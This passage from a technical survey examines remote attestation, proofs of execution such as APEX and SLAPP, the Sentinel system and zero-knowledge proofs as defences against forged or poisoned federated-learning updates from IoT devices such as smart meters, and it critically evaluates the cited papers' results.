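### Malware that arrives after the measurement

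Security researchers call the gap between measuring code and running it the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, calls nonces the usual countermeasure. A nonce stops a device from replaying an answer it gave before it was compromised. But malware can restore the approved program just before the check, so that the device computes a fresh, correct answer.

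De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the example of sensors that measure a city's energy use. If the operator attests them once per billing cycle, malware could falsify readings for most of the cycle and erase itself before the check. Frequent self-measurement would leave malware less time to act undetected, but they calculate that measuring often enough to catch all of it could leave a small device with no time for its actual work.

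Their own remedy, RATA, adds a small circuit that records when program memory last changed. Ordinary software cannot alter the record, and the device includes it in its evidence:

tag = MAC(K, nonce ‖ program memory ‖ time of last change)

RATA records when program memory last changed. If malware changes the program and later restores it, the verifier sees approved code with a modification time that matches no scheduled update. One version of RATA needs a secure clock, while the other works without one but has to authenticate the verifier's requests. The record also saves time, because a device doesn't have to hash all of its program memory again if nothing there has changed since its last accepted report.

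RATA needs a circuit inside the chip, so a firmware update cannot add it to an installed meter. It also monitors only program memory. The simple microcontrollers it targets can run code only from that memory, so installing malware has to change it. But an attacker who misuses the approved code writes nothing to program memory, so RATA does not detect the attack.

DICE has a further weakness, because the alias key stays the same from one restart to the next as long as the firmware does. In *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation*, Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber assumed an attacker with a copy of the firmware and a memory error to exploit over the network. The attacker obtained a valid alias key and installed malware that survived restarts, and the device continued to pass attestation. The team planted the memory error themselves, so the test shows what DICE cannot detect but not how often attackers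 could do this. They compared five remedies:

| Remedy | How it helps | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update that fixes the flaw | The device gets a new alias key, so a copy of the old one fails | The flaw may stay unknown for a long time |
| Secure boot with restarts that the operator can force | The chip refuses altered firmware at the next start | Needs a second chip or a trusted execution environment |
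| A nonce or counter in the key calculation | A copied key stops working after the next restart | Every new attestation needs a restart |
| Attesting first, then erasing the key | The key is gone before any network service starts | Every new attestation needs a restart |
| A memory-safe language such as Rust | Prevents many memory errors | Developers must rewrite existing code |

The team considers the third and fourth remedies the best choice for most uses. A restart before each training round is probably acceptable for a meter, though not for a car's control unit. But if the flaw remains, an attacker can exploit it again after the restart and take over the meter while it trains.

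### Approved code in the wrong order

In a code-reuse attack, the attacker exploits a memory error to make a program run its own instructions in an order the developer never intended. The code in memory does not change, so its hash stays correct.

*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program of six blocks. The program should run either A, B, E, D or A, C, F, D, depending on an authorisation check. An attacker who exploits an error in block E can make it jump from there to C, so that it runs A, B, E, C, F, D and executes the blocks reserved for authorised users even though the check failed.

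Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) survey the defences in *SoK*. Control-flow integrity checks the program's jumps on the device itself and typically stops the program when one breaks the rules. Control-flow attestation records the jumps and leaves the judgement to the verifier. In the second approach, the root of trust keeps a log of where each jump went and signs it together with the usual evidence:

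σ = Sign(sk, H(measurement, nonce, log))

The verifier compares the log with a map of the jumps the program may make. In the six-block example, the map has no jump from E to C, so the verifier rejects the run.

A log of jumps also exposes some attacks that local checks tend to miss. An attacker may be able to build a harmful path entirely out of permitted jumps, and a local check that examines each jump separately would accept every one. The verifier has the whole path, so it can in principle detect that the jumps make no sense together. Ammar and colleagues note that nobody had properly tested how well verifiers do this.

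Some attacks don't change the program's jumps. For example, an attacker might alter the learning rate α in the meter's memory before training starts. The program would then make its usual jumps but compute a different update. Data-flow attestation adds the program's inputs to the evidence, so the verifier can check the values as well as the path.

In federated learning, however, the inputs include the household's readings, which the client is supposed to keep private. If the client sent them to the verifier, the utility would have collected the data after all. Even a log of jumps can reveal something about the readings if the program's path depends on them. The client therefore needs a way to prove that it trained correctly without revealing its inputs.

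### What the verifier can learn from the log

Early designs kept the evidence small by combining all the jumps into one hash. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, compare this with two other formats:

| Evidence | Size | What the verifier can learn about an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One hash of the whole path | Fixed | At most that the path was not a permitted one |
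| Full list of jumps | Grows with the run | Which jump went wrong and where it led |
| List of forward jumps, hash of function returns | In between | That some return went wrong, but not which |

The hash is hard to check because the verifier has to work out which path produced it. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ possible paths, or about a million, and one with 40 has about a trillion. If no permitted path gives a matching hash, something went wrong, but the verifier is very unlikely to find out what.

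A full list helps only if someone can interpret it. Ammar and colleagues found that most research concentrated on producing evidence and either left the verifier for later or gave it only simple checks. No study they reviewed had shown that a verifier could trace a complex attack to its cause. SABRE, a tool by Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, partly fills this gap. It starts from a corrupted jump in the log and works backwards to the instruction responsible. It then generates a patch without the program's source code, which a meter maker may not have for purchased components. SABRE covers buffer overflows and the use of memory the program has already released, which are two common kinds of memory error.

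The map of permitted jumps can also be too broad. Programs often calculate a jump's destination while they run, and no known method finds the exact set of valid destinations in a complex program. Maps therefore tend to allow too many destinations, some of which an attacker may be able to exploit. Most control-flow attestation designs target small programs that run without an operating system, so a Linux client is much harder to attest than a meter.

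### Attestation, auditing and their cost

A hijacked device can refuse to send its log. The server can then reject the update, which is enough for attestation, but nobody learns how the attacker got in. Runtime auditing adds a guarantee that the evidence eventually reaches the verifier, even if an attacker controls the device's ordinary software.

TRACES provides this on existing chips with TrustZone-M. Before an operation starts, code in the Secure World hashes the program and makes its memory read-only, so the program cannot change between the measurement and the end of the operation. The Secure World regains control when the operation finishes, a timer runs out or the log is full. It then sends the log and keeps the ordinary software stopped until the verifier replies. If the log shows an attack, the verifier can order the device to disable or wipe the program.

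The attacker can still do damage until the next report, which could be up to five seconds away with the prototype's timer. Anyone who can block the meter's messages can also keep its program paused, since the Secure World does not resume it without an answer. Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues describe a looser setting that lets the program run for one more interval, but this would also give a hijacked program more time.

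In tests on a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 board, the logging instructions alone lengthened a distance-sensor task from 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds and a search routine from 0.6 to 13.4 milliseconds. Including the time to create, send and check the reports, the total delay was about 12.5 to 268 milliseconds, most of it spent on transmission.

Training could produce a much longer log. The larger test programs used about four bytes per entry, so the prototype's 50 KB of log memory held around 12,500 entries. A training run with a million entries would fill that memory 80 times. Sending the 4 MB over the prototype's serial cable would take more than 40 seconds, while the small network on the meter board trained in about three. But TRACES reduces simple loops to a single count, and training consists largely of loops, so the real log might be far shorter.

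*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) reduces the waiting by splitting the log in half, so the program can keep running and fill one half while the device sends the other. In tests with four applications and a network delay of 100 milliseconds per round trip, an older design that always waits lengthened running times by 49% to 71% relative to attestation without guaranteed delivery. The new design lengthened them by 25% to 41%, or by 16% to 23% with twice as much log memory. But a hijacked program can now keep running while the verifier examines the first half of the log. The design also needs a modified processor with about 17% more registers.

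*WarpGuard* (2026), which extends control-flow attestation to graphics processors, reports that recording a program's path is the method's main source of delay. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) avoids a full recording by using counters that many processors already have, such as the one for completed instructions. A separate protected program is meant to check whether any permitted path could have produced the counts. This would keep the evidence on the device, which could suit federated learning, but the prototype did the checking on another computer.

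The counts detect deviations well only over short stretches of code. In tests with a small cryptographic program, the method caught 74% to 80% of simulated deviations when every stretch counted equally. It caught almost none when stretches were weighted by their number of instructions, because the longest stretches contained most of the instructions and were the hardest to check. Adding 49 measurement points increased the number of stretches from 30 to 102,619. Frequent checks make detection more reliable but slow the program down, and the tests used a multi-core RISC-V board, which is far more powerful than a typical meter.

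All these designs also assume that the root of trust has no exploitable errors. TRACES has 2,383 lines of trusted code, which people can review far more thoroughly than Trusted Firmware-M, but an attacker who found a flaw in that code could falsify the log.

### Forged reports from a stolen attestation key

Anyone who has meter 17's attestation key can forge its reports. A detailed control-flow log does not help, because the attacker can forge the log too.

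Researchers have extracted keys in this way from certified and widely used hardware. *TPM-FAIL* recovered private keys from two kinds of TPM found in ordinary computers, one of which had a Common Criteria EAL4+ security certificate. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon's security chips. TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments of server processors, followed in October 2025.

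| Break | Access needed | Products affected | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail | Software on the computer that contains the TPM | Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM chip | STMicroelectronics advised limiting how often each key signs and controlling access to keys |
| EUCLEAK | Possession of the device, plus laboratory equipment | Infineon security chips, including those in older YubiKey 5 login keys | Yubico replaced the affected code in new keys but cannot update old ones |
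| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server's memory | Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5 memory | Both companies regard physical attacks as outside their products' security promises |

CIRCL's *CVE-2019-16863 (GCVE-0-2019-16863)* lists STMicroelectronics ST33TPHF2ESPI devices from before 12 September 2019 as affected. STMicroelectronics also recommends encrypting the data that a computer sends to the TPM for signing. These measures make it harder to obtain a key, but they don't stop a stolen key from working, so an operator who installs a fix also has to replace any keys that may already have leaked.

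The researchers behind the TEE.fail attack forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on the same server protections. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

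A server's attestation secrets can also leak without any hardware tampering. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

TEE.fail and the EPYC attack concern servers and do not apply to a meter's microcontroller. They matter in federated learning if the operator runs the verifier or the aggregation server on an affected processor and relies on its attestation. TPM-Fail concerns computers with a TPM, so the closest IoT equivalent is a Linux gateway that contains one. EUCLEAK is the most relevant to small devices, because makers put the same kind of security chip in them, and an attacker can take a meter to a laboratory. An August 2026 CERT/CC advisory (Sarvepalli, 2026) listed AMD and Intel among the vendors affected by newly reported TPM flaws.

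For servers, *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for hardware fixes is unrealistic and proposes that an organisation also vouch for the machines. This makes sense in a locked data centre, where the organisation can control who touches the hardware. A utility can't control who touches a meter in a tenant's hallway, but it can give each meter its own attestation key and revoke that key if it learns of a theft.

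### A genuine report from another device

An attacker may not need to steal the key if a genuine device will produce a report on request. Suppose the attacker's computer receives the verifier's nonce and passes it to a genuine, uncompromised meter. The meter measures its approved firmware and returns a valid report, which the computer presents as its own. The computer security researcher Bryan Parno named this the cuckoo attack in 2008. The nonce does not prevent this attack, because the meter generates a fresh report.

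Binding the report to the connection or the update prevents this, because the relaying computer can then use neither the meter's connection nor its own update. The server should also look up the attestation key in its register, because otherwise it could accept a valid report from meter 52 as evidence for an update from meter 17.

A valid report also doesn't prove that data arriving over the meter's connection came from the meter. Many devices run their encrypted connections in the ordinary software because the network code is there. Malware in that software could pass the session keys to another computer, which could then send data as if it were the meter. Having the isolated part sign the update directly prevents this, although malware may still get it to sign a false one.

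A valid report does not show where the meter is. If a tenant unscrews it and installs it in another building, its key and firmware stay the same, and it keeps producing valid reports. In theory the verifier could calculate a maximum distance to the meter by timing its reply, since no signal travels faster than light. But one millisecond of uncertainty in the round-trip time makes the distance uncertain by about 150 kilometres, and the RISC-V board needed at least five seconds to produce a report. Ordinary attestation therefore can't provide a useful estimate of distance, and the utility has to rely on seals, inspections and its installation records.

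### False conditions and dishonest owners

Even if the right meter runs the right code in the right order, its readings may be false. If an owner routes some current around the meter, it correctly measures what passes through it but misses the rest, and everything in the attestation report is still true. Moving the sensor's driver into the Secure World stops malware from replacing readings on their way to the training program, but it doesn't change what reaches the sensor.

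Attestation also can't establish what a device's owner intends, because the maker's endorsement covers only the hardware and there is no equivalent for the owner. Someone who buys 100 genuine thermostats and puts them all in one heated cupboard controls 100 clients with valid reports.

Independent measurements can expose some of this. A utility can compare the meters on a street with the meter at the transformer that supplies them. If the transformer delivered 1,000 kWh, the households reported 930 and the cables normally lose 30, then 40 kWh are missing. The comparison does not show which household is responsible. It also misses an owner who reports the correct total but shifts consumption between hours to distort the forecast. Comparing hourly figures could detect this, but the utility would have to collect them, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

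For thermostats, there may be no total to compare with, and rejecting unusual updates would also exclude some honest households. The main protection is then to limit each client's influence, because this works the same way whether a bad update comes from malware, a faulty sensor or a dishonest owner.

### Can timing replace a hardware secret?

Devices with no protected place for an attestation key cannot use the methods described so far. Software-based attestation tries to detect tampering by timing the device's response instead of relying on a secret key. The verifier sends a random challenge, which the device uses to calculate a checksum over its memory. If malware has changed that memory, it must do extra work to produce the checksum that clean memory would give, so the response should arrive late.

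Suppose a clean device computes the checksum in one second and malware would add 10%. Over a short cable where the delay varies by one millisecond, the verifier could easily tell 1.0 seconds from 1.1. If the delay varies by 200 milliseconds, as it may over a mobile network, the response times of clean and infected devices overlap. For this reason, *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* rules out timing-based methods for devices that communicate over the internet.

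Running the checksum for longer would help with the variation. At five seconds, the same malware would add 500 milliseconds, which stands out even on the slower network. But the method also assumes that the device gets no help from another computer. An ordinary computer with a copy of the approved firmware could calculate the checksum much faster than a meter and send the result on time, and a longer checksum only gives it more time. Because the device has no secret key, the result doesn't show which machine calculated it.

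The verifier must also know the device's exact processor and clock speed. It has to assume that nobody has found a faster way to calculate the checksum than its designer's, and that the checksum covers every part of memory where malware could hide. Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues describe these as strong assumptions about the attacker and about how close the checksum code is to the fastest possible version.

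In *On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices* (2009), Claude Castelluccia and colleagues examined software-based attestation schemes that rely on strict time limits or on leaving malware no free memory. On commercially available sensors, an attacker who controlled the software could keep malicious code on the device and still pass the check. They argued that the schemes would be difficult to repair. Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, who had helped design some of the schemes, published a refutation in 2010.

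*A Security Framework for the Analysis and Design of Software Attestation* (Armknecht et al., 2013) sets out formal conditions under which a software attestation scheme would be provably secure. This answers the broadest version of the criticism by showing that the idea can work in principle. The result is less useful to a utility, which would have to show that every meter model meets the conditions and that no meter is getting help from a faster computer.

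Timing is therefore a poor basis for accepting updates over the internet. Even a successful check would only describe the meter's memory at that moment, and the meter would still have no protected key to sign the update that followed. The method is more plausible when a technician connects a laptop directly to the meter and disconnects the meter from its network. The delay is then short and steady, and the technician can see that no other computer is helping. Such a visit could find malware on an old meter, but it would not protect training rounds after the technician leaves.

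## Can a device prove that it trained as instructed?

Ideally, before accepting an update from meter 17, the server would verify that the approved training program ran on that meter from start to finish, began with the weights the server sent, used readings that came from the sensor, and produced exactly this update. A log of the program's jumps isn't enough, because a run on invented readings can follow the same path as a run on real ones.

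### Proof that a function ran

A proof of execution supplies part of this. It is evidence that a particular function ran to completion on a device and produced a particular output. In *APEX*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2020) presented what they believe is the first such system for very small devices with simple 8-bit and 16-bit chips.

APEX adds a small circuit beside the processor. The circuit controls a single bit, the EXEC flag, which software can read but not write. A proof takes four steps:

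1. The verifier sends a random challenge and specifies which part of memory holds the function and which part will hold its output.
2. When the processor reaches the function's first instruction, the circuit sets EXEC to 1.
3. The function runs. The circuit sets EXEC back to 0 if an interrupt diverts the processor, if anything changes the function's code or the challenge, or if other code writes to the output.
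4. Code in read-only memory computes a MAC over the function's code, its output, the challenge and EXEC.

EXEC can return to 1 only if execution restarts from the first instruction. If malware runs its own code and then restores the approved code, EXEC is still 0 in the evidence, so the verifier rejects that evidence.

*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, demonstrates the idea with a fire sensor. The function's code specifies which pin of the chip to read, so a valid proof shows that the reported temperature came from that pin. On an 8 MHz chip, computing the MAC took at most about 0.9 seconds, even if the function and its output filled all 8 KB of program memory.

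The circuit is small. Together with the attestation hardware it relies on, it adds 44 registers and 302 look-up tables (the basic logic units of a reprogrammable chip), about 6% and 16% more than the unmodified processor has. The paper's lower figures, 2% and 12%, compare APEX with a processor that already has the attestation hardware. The team estimates that even the smallest hardware design for control-flow attestation would roughly double this processor's look-up tables and quadruple its registers. But APEX needs a modified chip, so a utility can't add it to meters it has already installed.

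### Outside inputs and private readings

Training needs input from outside the device and data from earlier runs, while a function that reads a temperature needs neither. In *SLAPP*, the design behind the meter prototype, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes explain why the original kind of proof therefore cannot cover federated learning.

The proof has to cover the inputs (W, t and α), because otherwise malware could change α before the run and still get a valid proof.

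The stored data are a harder problem because the meter collects its dataset D over several days and keeps it between runs in ordinary memory, where malware can rewrite it. If D were public, the meter could send it to the server after each run and get it back as a signed input to the next one. But in federated learning the server must not see D, so the meter has to check D itself, in a way that the server can rely on.

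Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes call the stronger guarantee a proof of stateful execution. It shows that function F ran with inputs I and stored data S and returned the output O:

O = F_S(I)

It also shows that S had not changed since the last proven run, and it reveals nothing about S beyond what O reveals.

### One run of SLAPP

SLAPP (System-Level Approach for Poisoning Prevention) uses TrustZone-M, which is already on the market, so it needs no special circuit. The Secure World holds three trusted functions, Execute, CheckState and SetState. The training program stays in the Non-Secure World, along with any malware.

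1. The server writes a request that names the function F and gives its inputs I, here W, t and α. It adds a counter c that rises with every request, and signs all three.
2. The meter's ordinary software passes the request to Execute. Execute checks the server's signature, checks that c is higher than in any request it has accepted before, and makes sure that no other run is in progress.
3. Execute turns off interrupts so that no other program can cut in. It then hashes the whole program memory of the Non-Secure World together with the request: h = H(program memory, F, I, c).
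4. Execute starts F, which first calls CheckState. CheckState hashes D and compares the result with the hash that the Secure World kept from the last proven run.
5. F trains the model on D.
6. F calls SetState, which stores the hash of D as it now stands. SetState does this only during an active run in which CheckState has succeeded.
7. F returns the new weights O to Execute. If F used D but the check in step 4 failed, Execute stops without producing a proof. Otherwise it signs the result: σ = Sign(sk, H(h, O)).
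8. Execute turns interrupts back on, and the ordinary software sends O and σ to the server.

The server has the expected contents of the meter's program memory, so it can calculate h itself and check σ. It also has to inspect the approved training program to confirm that F calls CheckState at the start, calls SetState at the end, and never turns interrupts back on.

The design works even though training runs where the malware is, because Execute hashes the program memory immediately before the run and, with interrupts off, nothing but F can run until F returns. Malware in program memory changes h. If malware never calls Execute, there is no σ to send, and if it alters O afterwards, σ no longer matches.

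SLAPP therefore prevents the kind of key misuse that a secure element cannot, because Execute signs only what F has just returned and does not accept finished updates from the ordinary software.

### From sensor readings to an update

CheckState shows only that D has not changed since the last proven run. For D to be genuine, it must have started out genuine, and so must every later change. SLAPP handles this in three stages, each of which uses the procedure above with a different function as F:

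- **Setup:** F empties D.
- **Collect:** F reads the sensor and adds the reading to D. The server requests this once for each reading.
- **Train:** F trains on D and returns the new weights.

Let D₀ be the empty list and D_j the list after j readings. After Setup, the Secure World stores the hash H(D₀). Each Collect run can start only from the list whose hash is stored. The run adds one reading from the approved sensor code, and the stored hash changes from H(D_{j−1}) to H(D_j). After 120 readings, the Secure World therefore holds the hash of a list that only the approved code has written. The Train stage produces a proof only if D is still that list.

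A Collect run returns no output. The server learns that the meter took a reading, but not what the reading was.

The drawback is that the server has to request every reading. Five days of hourly readings require 122 requests per meter: one for Setup, 120 for Collect and one for Train. A fleet of a million meters would need about 280 requests per second. Checking the responses should be manageable, because an ordinary desktop computer verified the training proofs of 500 clients and averaged their models in less than a second. A worse problem is that a meter misses a reading if it is offline when the request is due. Malware can also deliberately corrupt D. SLAPP will detect the change but can't restore the readings, so the server has to start again from Setup.

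### What it costs on the meter board

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested three versions on a board with a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 processor. They used a simple function that adds up sensor readings, so nearly all the time in this table is the cost of the proof:

| Method of signing | Trusted code | Peak Secure World data | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (HMAC-SHA256) | 17.5 KB | 2.74 KB | 0.67 s |
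| Conventional signature (ECDSA) | 35.0 KB | 3.29 KB | about 1 s |
| Quantum-resistant signature (SPHINCS+) | 24.5 KB | 9.22 KB | about 20 s |

With a MAC, most of the time goes into hashing 256 KB of program memory. A smaller program would make the proof faster.

The federated learning test used the MAC version, with the board connected to an energy-metering module. The model, a small LSTM (a neural network for sequences), predicted electricity use one hour ahead. Setup took about 0.68 seconds, as did each Collect run. The Train stage took 3.76 seconds, including 3.07 for the training itself. Over five days, with 120 Collect runs, that comes to about 86 seconds of work, nearly all of it for collecting readings. With the quantum-resistant signature, the Collect runs alone would take about 40 minutes.

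The paper reports that SLAPP adds around 3% to training time, based on a separate test with larger datasets in which training took about 23 seconds and SLAPP added about 0.6 seconds. A proof takes a mostly fixed amount of time, so the relative overhead is higher for short runs. For the load-forecasting model, it was about 20% of the training time. Neither percentage includes the Collect runs. For a meter on mains power, 86 seconds in five days is still very little, though it might matter for a battery-powered sensor.

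Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes also built a version that runs the training inside the Secure World. It took almost exactly as long, but it needed more secure storage (71.3 KB instead of 17.4 KB) and more secure working memory (32 KB instead of 4.7 KB). Its trusted code would also have to change whenever the operator changed the training program.

A more serious drawback is that the meter can do nothing else while F runs. Three seconds without interrupts may be acceptable for a meter, but not for a controller that has to stop a motor on time. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, a system that removes this restriction for ordinary proofs of execution. PEARTS runs on the same kind of processor alongside FreeRTOS, a common operating system for microcontrollers. Other tasks may interrupt the function,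 but the Secure World monitors the function's code, data and peripherals for interference. The verifier can also see where each interruption occurred and how long it lasted, because a long enough delay could change the result. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes describe a similar change for SLAPP, in which the Secure World would make the relevant memory read-only instead of turning interrupts off.

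### How perfect is the detection?

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes state that SLAPP achieves "100% true positive and true negative rates" no matter how the attacker adapts. In their federated learning simulations, it caught one attacker who altered D before training and another who altered O afterwards. CheckState and σ are designed to catch these attacks, so the simulations show that the prototype works but do not measure how often it would fail. The claim rests on the security argument, which holds only under certain assumptions.

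The first assumption is that the Secure World is intact. TrustZone-M has to work as designed, the trusted code must have no exploitable error, and the key sk must stay secret. SLAPP's trusted code is small enough to review closely, but its formal verification is still future work. APEX's circuit, by contrast, has been verified with computer-checked proofs.

SLAPP also assumes that the training program has no errors that an attacker could exploit while it runs. This is a larger assumption, because the ordinary part of the prototype took up 57 KB. The signed inputs help because they prevent an attacker from feeding the program weights it chose. But if an attacker exploited a memory error during training, h would still match, because it covers the program's code and not the path taken through that code.

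The threat model excludes physical attacks and manipulation of whatever the sensor measures. The 100% therefore refers to whether the approved code produced the update from readings it took itself, not to whether the update is good for the model.

The promise of no false alarms also depends on the server having an up-to-date copy of each meter's firmware.

Within these limits, SLAPP lets the server reject every forged update, even if malware controls the ordinary software of most meters. No robust averaging rule can do this. SLAPP also doesn't penalise an unusual household, because it never compares one client's update with another's. It makes FedProx enforceable too, because a compromised client can't skip the extra term if that term is part of the function it has to prove it ran.

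One conflict remains, because secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but the server needs O to check σ. In principle, F could add the random masks itself so that the signature would cover the masked update, but the prototype did not do this.

### Sentinel: recording the training run

The assumption that the training program has no exploitable errors is harder to defend on a Linux client, where the program may depend on a large machine learning library. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) do not make this assumption in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. Their system, Sentinel, records what the training program does as it runs, and the server checks the record.

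The operator first instruments the training code by adding instructions that report its calls, returns and branches, much as in control-flow attestation, and track its most important variables. Some of these variables, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset, should stay the same throughout training, so Sentinel makes them read-only before training starts. For variables that have to change, such as the weights, the gradients and the loss (the model's error), Sentinel records how they change and what they depend on.

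A recorder in a trusted execution environment (TEE) stores the reports. At the end of the round it signs

σ = Sign(sk, H(CF, CV, δ, ch))

CF records the program's path, CV records its variables, δ is the update, and ch is the server's challenge for that round.

The server checks the signature and then compares the path with a map of the paths the program may take. It also checks that the fixed variables stayed fixed and that the others changed only in legitimate ways. The weights, for example, may change only in the step that applies the gradients, and the gradients must come from the program's own calculation. If any check fails, the server leaves the update out of the average.

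Full records of this kind are often too long to be practical, but training repeats a few operations in a regular order, so its records can be shorter. For one pass over 64 to 256 examples, the records were 2 to 119 KB long, and the server checked each in about 2 to 6 milliseconds.

Sentinel's record begins when the program loads its data. It has no equivalent of SLAPP's Collect stage, so it cannot show that the readings in a file came from the sensor. Sentinel also requires more of the device to be trusted. Zhang and colleagues treat the privileged code that manages memory as trusted, and on a Linux board this is normally the kernel. Sentinel's guarantees therefore do not cover an attacker who has taken over the kernel, whereas SLAPP's threat model includes an attacker who controls all the software in the Non-Secure World.

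### Do Sentinel's results hold up?

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 30 rounds, with two collections of small images, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). In half of the tests, every client had images from all the categories. In the rest, each client had images from only a random half of the categories.

In the targeted attacks, the attacker wanted the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain trigger. The table shows how often this worked across eight tests:

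| Method | Lowest attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 8.4% | 70.5% |
| Krum | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Median | 44.1% | 93.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 35.7% | 80.0% |
| Bulyan | 66.0% | 95.0% |
| FLTrust | 0.1% | 49.5% |
| Sentinel | 0% | 0% |

Bulyan is a robust rule related to Krum, and FLTrust compares updates with one that the server trains on its own clean data.

Sentinel's zeros are less surprising than they look, because its checks are designed to detect exactly what the attacks did, which was either to redirect the program to a malicious training step or to replace its results. Once the server has removed every malicious client, it averages only honest updates, so no attack can succeed. The other methods probably did worse than usual because the attacks were variants of ones aimed at Krum. Plain averaging, which has no defence, did better than Krum, Bulyan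 and the median in all eight tests. The description of the set-up does not say how many of the 100 clients were malicious, so it is unclear how these results relate to a realistic attack.

In the untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues write, Sentinel achieved the highest accuracy. Their table supports this in five of eight tests. In the other three, all on CIFAR-10, the median did slightly better:

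| Attack method and data | Sentinel | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected program, all categories | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Replaced results, all categories | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| Replaced results, half the categories | 65.0% | 65.5% |

Krum appears to have done far better still in the last two, with 88.5% and 84.0%, but those entries are probably mistakes, because no other method exceeded 69.0% on CIFAR-10 in any test, with or without a targeted attack. The gaps between Sentinel and the median are small, and Sentinel's results were more consistent overall, so the error is mainly in the claim that Sentinel always came first.

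Zhang and colleagues measured Sentinel's overhead on Raspberry Pi 5 boards with four combinations of model and data. Sentinel lengthened training by a reported 8.7% to 20.0% and increased memory use by less than 1%. In one case, the paper reports an 18.7% increase in training time, but its run times of 8.20 and 9.37 seconds give 14.3%. A time of 9.73 seconds would give 18.7%, so someone may have swapped two digits. The overall range is the same either way.

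It is harder to tell how much of Sentinel ran inside a real TEE. In the accuracy tests, a GPU server and three Raspberry Pi boards simulated all 100 clients. In the overhead tests, each board trained a model while a "parallel trusted training recorder" ran alongside. Zhang and colleagues write that the recorder relies on calls into TrustZone, but they name no TEE software and don't separately report the overhead of switching between the Normal and Secure Worlds. The percentages are therefore reasonable evidence of the overhead of tracing the training program, but weak evidence of Sentinel's overhead with full isolation, particularly if each recorded event required a switch into the Secure World.

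### Proofs without trusted hardware

SLAPP and Sentinel both fail if an attacker gets into the protected part of the device. A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on that part staying secure. It is data that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it.

For training, the client first publishes a commitment to its dataset, a short value that fixes the data without revealing them. It then proves that

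O = Train(W, t, α; D)

where D is the dataset behind the commitment. The security of the proof is mathematical. Even an attacker who controls the whole client, including its hardware, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for weights that did not come from the stated calculation.

The obstacle is the time it takes to create the proof. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for an image network with ten million weights. At that rate, a client that makes five passes over 160 images in groups of 16 would need more than 18 hours to prove its 50 steps. Checking the proof takes about a tenth of a second, regardless of the number of steps. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a lower figure of about 15 minutes per step for the same system.

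Other systems are faster but need powerful machines. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a network that also has ten million weights, using software written for graphics processors. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds and 23.6 GB of memory per step, even though it adjusts only a small set of weights added to a language model. That much memory is about 90,000 times the meter board's working memory.

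The meter's load-forecasting network is tiny by comparison, so a proof for it should take far less computation. But none of these measurements comes from a microcontroller, and SLAPP's time of about 0.65 seconds will be hard to match on the same chip.

Some researchers reduce the computation by proving less. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model because of the computation required. In their method, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves how well the model performs on that data. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, counting only the main operations. This method suits a company that wants to keep its model secret. A federated learning server usually receives the client's weights and can run such a test itself, so the proof would be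 useful only if secure aggregation hid the individual updates.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that a finished model is close to the best possible one for its data. The size of the statement to prove doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The method works for simpler models whose training is a convex optimization problem, which has no misleading local optima. Even for these models, it suits federated learning poorly, because a client is supposed to take a few steps from the shared weights, not find the best model for its own household.

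### Why the data can still be false

A commitment prevents a client from changing its data later, but it doesn't show where the data came from. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving the training of decision-tree models, defines security as requiring only that a successful prover "know" a dataset that produces the committed model under the stated training method. An invented dataset meets that condition as well as a real one. An attacker with meter 17's client key could make up 120 readings, train on them correctly and attach a valid proof.

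Even with real data, a correct run can produce a biased result. Tan and colleagues point out that a trainer who picks the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, can use it to influence the model. In federated learning, the server could choose the seed instead and send it with the other inputs.

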